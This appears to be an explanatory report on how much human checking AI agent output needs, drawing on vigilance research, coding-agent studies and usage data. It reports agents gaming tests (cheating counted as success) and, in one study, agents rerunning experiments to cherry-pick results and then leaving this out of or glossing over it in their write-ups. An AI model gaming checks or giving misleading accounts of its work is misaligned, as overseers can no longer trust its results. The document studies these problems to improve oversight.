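Even with one agent and one smooth trend, the dates span more than four years, and differences between kinds of work would widen that range. In March, Cotra thought agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks, such as writing a C compiler. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* expected 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. It put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%.

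The two predictions are compatible because a large part of research is hard to verify. An agent can port a program by revising the new version until it behaves like the old one in tests, but it has no test for whether an experiment was worth running. A research group could therefore hand over most of its programming years before it lets an agent choose its experiments.

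## How much checking remains as AI becomes more reliable

An office that lets agents do most of its programming, or any other work, still has to decide how much of the output people should check. Suppose a system does N tasks with reliability q. Reviewers detect a share s of the faulty outputs and correct every fault they detect. The number of escaped errors is then

N(1 − q)(1 − s).

The figures in the table are invented for illustration. In this example, review takes ten minutes per task, and reviewers catch 80% of faults when one output in ten is faulty but only 60% when one in a hundred is.

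| System | Tasks | Faulty outputs | Caught | Escaped | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% reliable | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 167 hours |
| 99% reliable | 1,000 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 167 hours |
| 99% reliable | 10,000 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 1,667 hours |
| 99% reliable, no review | 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 10 | None |

On the same 1,000 tasks, the better system cuts escaped errors from 20 to 4. If the office then gives it ten times as much work, 40 errors escape and review takes one person almost ten months. Escaped errors stay below 20 only if the workload grows less than fivefold.

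Reviewers also spend more time per fault they catch, about two hours with the first system and 28 with the second. Without any review, the second system's output contains ten errors per 1,000 tasks, half as many as remain in the first system's output after review. Whether stopping one error is worth 28 hours of review depends on the damage the error would do, as with the earlier threshold for skipping review.

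Escaped errors can never outnumber faulty outputs, which limits how far worse checking can offset a gain in reliability. If faults become ten times rarer, fewer errors escape even if reviewers stop catching any, provided they used to catch less than 90%. If they used to catch more, the number of escaped errors can rise. For example, reviewers who catch 95% of 100 faults per 1,000 tasks let five errors through. If faults then fall to 10 per 1,000 tasks and reviewers catch only 40% of them, six get through.

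### Why rare faults are easy to miss

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes the problem in industrial plants. It cites vigilance experiments in which, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display where little happened. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators who no longer do the work also lose the skills they need to judge it. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on former manual operators, whose experience later generations would not have.

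Experiments on automation partly support this. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 40 people worked in a flight simulation while an automatic system watched for malfunctions. They noticed the system's failures much less often when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people monitored automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They detected failures almost equally well on all the displays, which is evidence against a simple link between reliability and poor checking. However, each person watched all the displays, so they may have trusted the whole set equally. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. In a written report,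 a miss would be something important that the AI left out.

In visual search experiments, participants decide whether an image contains a target, such as a weapon in a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Per 1,000 images, the number of missed targets would still fall from 35 to three, because detection drops much less than the number of targets.

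Extremely rare targets can get through more often than more common ones. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* studied millions of trials from a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If the items appeared exactly 1% and 0.15% of the time, players would miss 0.8 of the more common items per 1,000 bags and 1.1 of the rarer ones, even though the more common items would appear almost seven times as often.

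*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change reliably. Radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data. Few studies covered targets rarer than 1%, the range that would matter most for checking a very reliable AI.

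A change in the evidence people require should be easier to reverse than a loss of ability, but it isn't the only explanation for why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of trials and attributed the misses mainly to lapses of attention. Asking reviewers to be more suspicious would do little to prevent misses of that kind.

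Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, which reminded them that targets were rare. In recent studies of road hazards and blood cells, the shift appeared only with such feedback. People who review AI output seldom find out immediately whether they missed something, so many laboratory results may exaggerate how much their checking will decline. In some classification tasks without feedback, people even began to apply the rare category too broadly, which in an office would mean more false alarms.

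None of this is a reason to prefer a less reliable system. Research reviewed in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* found that people with highly reliable automated aids decided faster and more accurately than people with less reliable ones. Below about 70% to 75% reliability, an aid could make people do worse than they would without it.

### An experiment with faulty code

A reviewer of AI output usually doesn't know what form a fault will take, unlike someone searching an X-ray for a weapon. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation. In the study, 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. On two tasks the agent's code was correct, on two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and on two it had a defect that the checks missed. Participants were warned in the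 instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they left in place, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect.

A visible failure made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is imprecise, and the order of the tasks made no difference overall. There is stronger evidence that participants improved between rounds. Their success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first solutions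 had done.

Participants missed most silent defects because the code looked finished and the checks had passed. Rarity can't explain the misses, because two-thirds of the agent's initial solutions were faulty. Participants might do even worse with a more reliable agent, although professionals who have to maintain the code would have more reason to look closely.

### How people supervise agents now

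Usage records show how much freedom people give agents, but not how many of the agents' errors people miss. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

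Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). Anthropic's interpretation is plausible, but it seems at odds with Bailey (2004), who concluded in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* that complex tasks and long experience may severely impair people's monitoring of very reliable systems. Both could be true, because users can interrupt more often and still miss faults that cause no visible trouble.

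The median turn, meaning how long Claude works before it stops, was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was steady across model releases, so Anthropic thinks users were also becoming more trusting or more ambitious. When Anthropic's own staff used Claude, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

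In data from Anthropic's public API, which lets other companies build on its models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Long tasks have too many steps for people to approve each one. Overall, 73% of actions appeared to have a person involved, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one that was. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see whether anyone checked the finished work later.

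Nearly half of the API actions were in software engineering, where the volume of output makes review hardest. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day on review would now need eight hours to keep up with Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code at the same reading pace, so people must either read faster or leave some of the code to automatic checks.

Approving individual actions is a poor substitute for review. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it changes a file or runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes an alternative in which a second AI system, called a classifier, checks each action for signs of danger. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, because they get tired of it and stop paying attention. He also points out that auto mode would not have prevented 11% of the harmful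 actions in Anthropic's comparison.

### Automatic tests

Automatic tests can replace review only where someone can state in advance what counts as correct, and they make the remaining errors rarer for the reviewer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are faulty and a test stops 90 of them. The reviewer receives 910 outputs, of which ten, or about 1%, are faulty, and may feel that there is nothing left to find. If the reviewer catches 39% of the faulty outputs, as in the experiment with silent defects, six escape. That is still far fewer than the 20 that escape when a reviewer who catches 80% works without a test.

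An agent can also pass a test by cheating. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted attempts to cheat as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers the measurement especially uncertain, but an office that checked only whether tests passed would be counting cheating as success, as the second estimate does. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, warns that a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench come from weak tests or leaked training data.

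### Review guided by the agent's confidence

If an agent can flag the answers it is likely to get wrong, people can check only those. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026) tested this on 750 clinical audit cases. The agent searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan, and stated its confidence in the answer. The researchers looked for the cheapest rule for sending answers to a clinician that let the agent and clinician together reach a set reliability, then tested the rule on new cases.

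Models with similar success rates can require different amounts of checking. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 audits.

Both shares are surprisingly high. If clinicians corrected every wrong answer they saw, reviewing a random 12% of GPT-5.4's answers would be enough to reach 76% accuracy on average. Some of the difference probably comes from the safety margin needed for the new cases to statistically support the target, and clinicians may not correct every error they see. Even at 76% accuracy, almost a quarter of the final answers could be wrong, which few hospitals would accept.

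The method fails when an agent is confident and wrong, and so far agents' confidence ratings have been a weak guide to whether they succeeded or failed. Setting the cut-off also requires cases with known answers, and new ones whenever the model or the work changes.

### Overstated reports

Reading an agent's summary instead of its work saves a lot of time, but only if the summary is honest. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new training method. Each agent had 3,000 GPU hours, and Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's produced no improvement.

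The agents' write-ups made their work look better than it was. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, so that luck would raise their scores. Fable 5 wrote during the work that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report left them out. Keeping only the best run can inflate a result considerably. If an unchanged method's score has a standard deviation of one point between runs, the best of ten runs is on average 1.5 points too high.

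Both reports also made old or useless techniques sound new and important. Owen and Bye say the write-ups were not directly untrue, which makes the problem harder to catch because every sentence can pass a fact-check even when the overall claim is wrong. The researchers had to check each result themselves, which used up much of the time the agents might have saved. The test covered one research problem, so it can't show how often this happens in ordinary work.

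A final answer can be misleading even when the agent hasn't exaggerated. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the logs of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system. In 26 of those runs, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. A reviewer who saw only that answer would not have known that the work had stopped early.

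### Sampling

Checking a random sample measures the error rate but removes few errors. Suppose an office reviews 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs from the 99%-reliable system, which takes 167 hours instead of 1,667. If reviewers catch 60% of the faults in the sample, they find six of the 100 faults in the full set and leave 94. From six faults in 1,000 outputs, the office can be 95% confident that the rate of detectable faults is between about 0.2% and 1.3%. The rate of all faults is higher because reviewers overlook some in the sample.

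Sampling works best when faults share a cause. If an update makes the agent misread every invoice from one supplier, a few bad samples are enough for the office to stop and redo the batch. When mistakes are unrelated, finding one doesn't help the office find the others. An office can also sample more heavily where errors would be expensive.

Reviewers rarely know their detection rate s. One way to estimate it is to plant known faults in the queue. If reviewers find 30 of 50 planted faults, s is probably between 45% and 74% for faults of that kind. Planted faults may also keep reviewers alert. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that people missed fewer rare targets when extra trials with known targets were mixed in and followed by feedback. The benefit depended on how often the same kind of target appeared in those trials, so planting arithmetic mistakes might do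 little to help a reviewer spot a missing source.

Other remedies have a weaker record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried several, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also caused more false alarms. Bainbridge warned against making the machine itself fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted faults avoid that problem if reviewers know that some faults are planted and someone removes them before anyone uses the work.

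### Reversible actions

Undoing a mistake reduces its harm even if no one caught it beforehand. To make this possible, an agent can work on a copy of a database or hold its emails for an hour before sending them. Someone still has to notice the mistake while it can be undone, and undoing it has to remove the cause.

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs from six systems of cooperating agents. Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Faults typically entered 18% of the way through the run and stayed hidden for most of the rest. Restoring an earlier state is therefore most useful when a person or program also finds out what went wrong.

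### A second model as reviewer

In 72% of those failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of these cases no agent acted on it. Wang and colleagues conclude that an independent judge reading this evidence could have caught many of the errors. But an AI system annotated the runs, and because the sample contained only failures, the study can't show how often such a judge would raise false alarms on good work. Even when something flagged a problem, as happened in 31% of the runs, no response removed the faulty information or plan.

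A second model adds less when it misses the same faults as the first check. Suppose a person would miss 20 of 100 faulty outputs and a model would miss 30. If their misses are unrelated, six faults get past both. If the model misses every fault the person misses, 20 get past both and the model adds nothing. The model catches 70% of the faults in either case, so an office can find out how much it adds only by giving both reviewers the same faulty outputs.

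Shared mistakes are a particular danger when one model checks another with similar training. Chen and colleagues report that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves without outside information, and warn that training and evaluation signals may rest on the same assumptions. AI reviewers can also be lenient. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge accepted more than twice as many freelance projects as people did. A second model should do better if it has its own evidence, such as the original data or the full log, or if it can run the program.

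### What to record before cutting review

A success rate measures how many outputs are faulty, but the amount of oversight needed also depends on the kind of fault. Suppose two systems are both 99% reliable, so each produces ten faults per 1,000 tasks. One omits attachments. Reviewers catch 95% of these faults, and each one they miss wastes an hour, for a total of half an hour. The other gets figures wrong. Reviewers catch 40% of these errors, and each one they miss wastes 100 hours, for a total of 600 hours. The first system needs little review, while the second needs either much better checks or different work. To tell such systems apart, an office has to record how serious each kind of fault is and how easily reviewers can detect it, as well as the success rate.

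A time saving that includes review has a different limitation. It depends on how much checking people did during the measurement, and it rises when they check less, as in Lijo's example of the two analysts. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the silent defect and 10.8 minutes on those where they found it. They probably spent some of the extra time fixing the defect, but on a time sheet, the tasks where they missed it would have looked more efficient.

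An office that wants to cut review can time it separately from the rest of the task and keep planting known faults in the work as it reduces review time. If reviewers still find as many of the planted faults in less time, the saving is probably real. If they find fewer, some of the time saved will go to repairing missed errors later.
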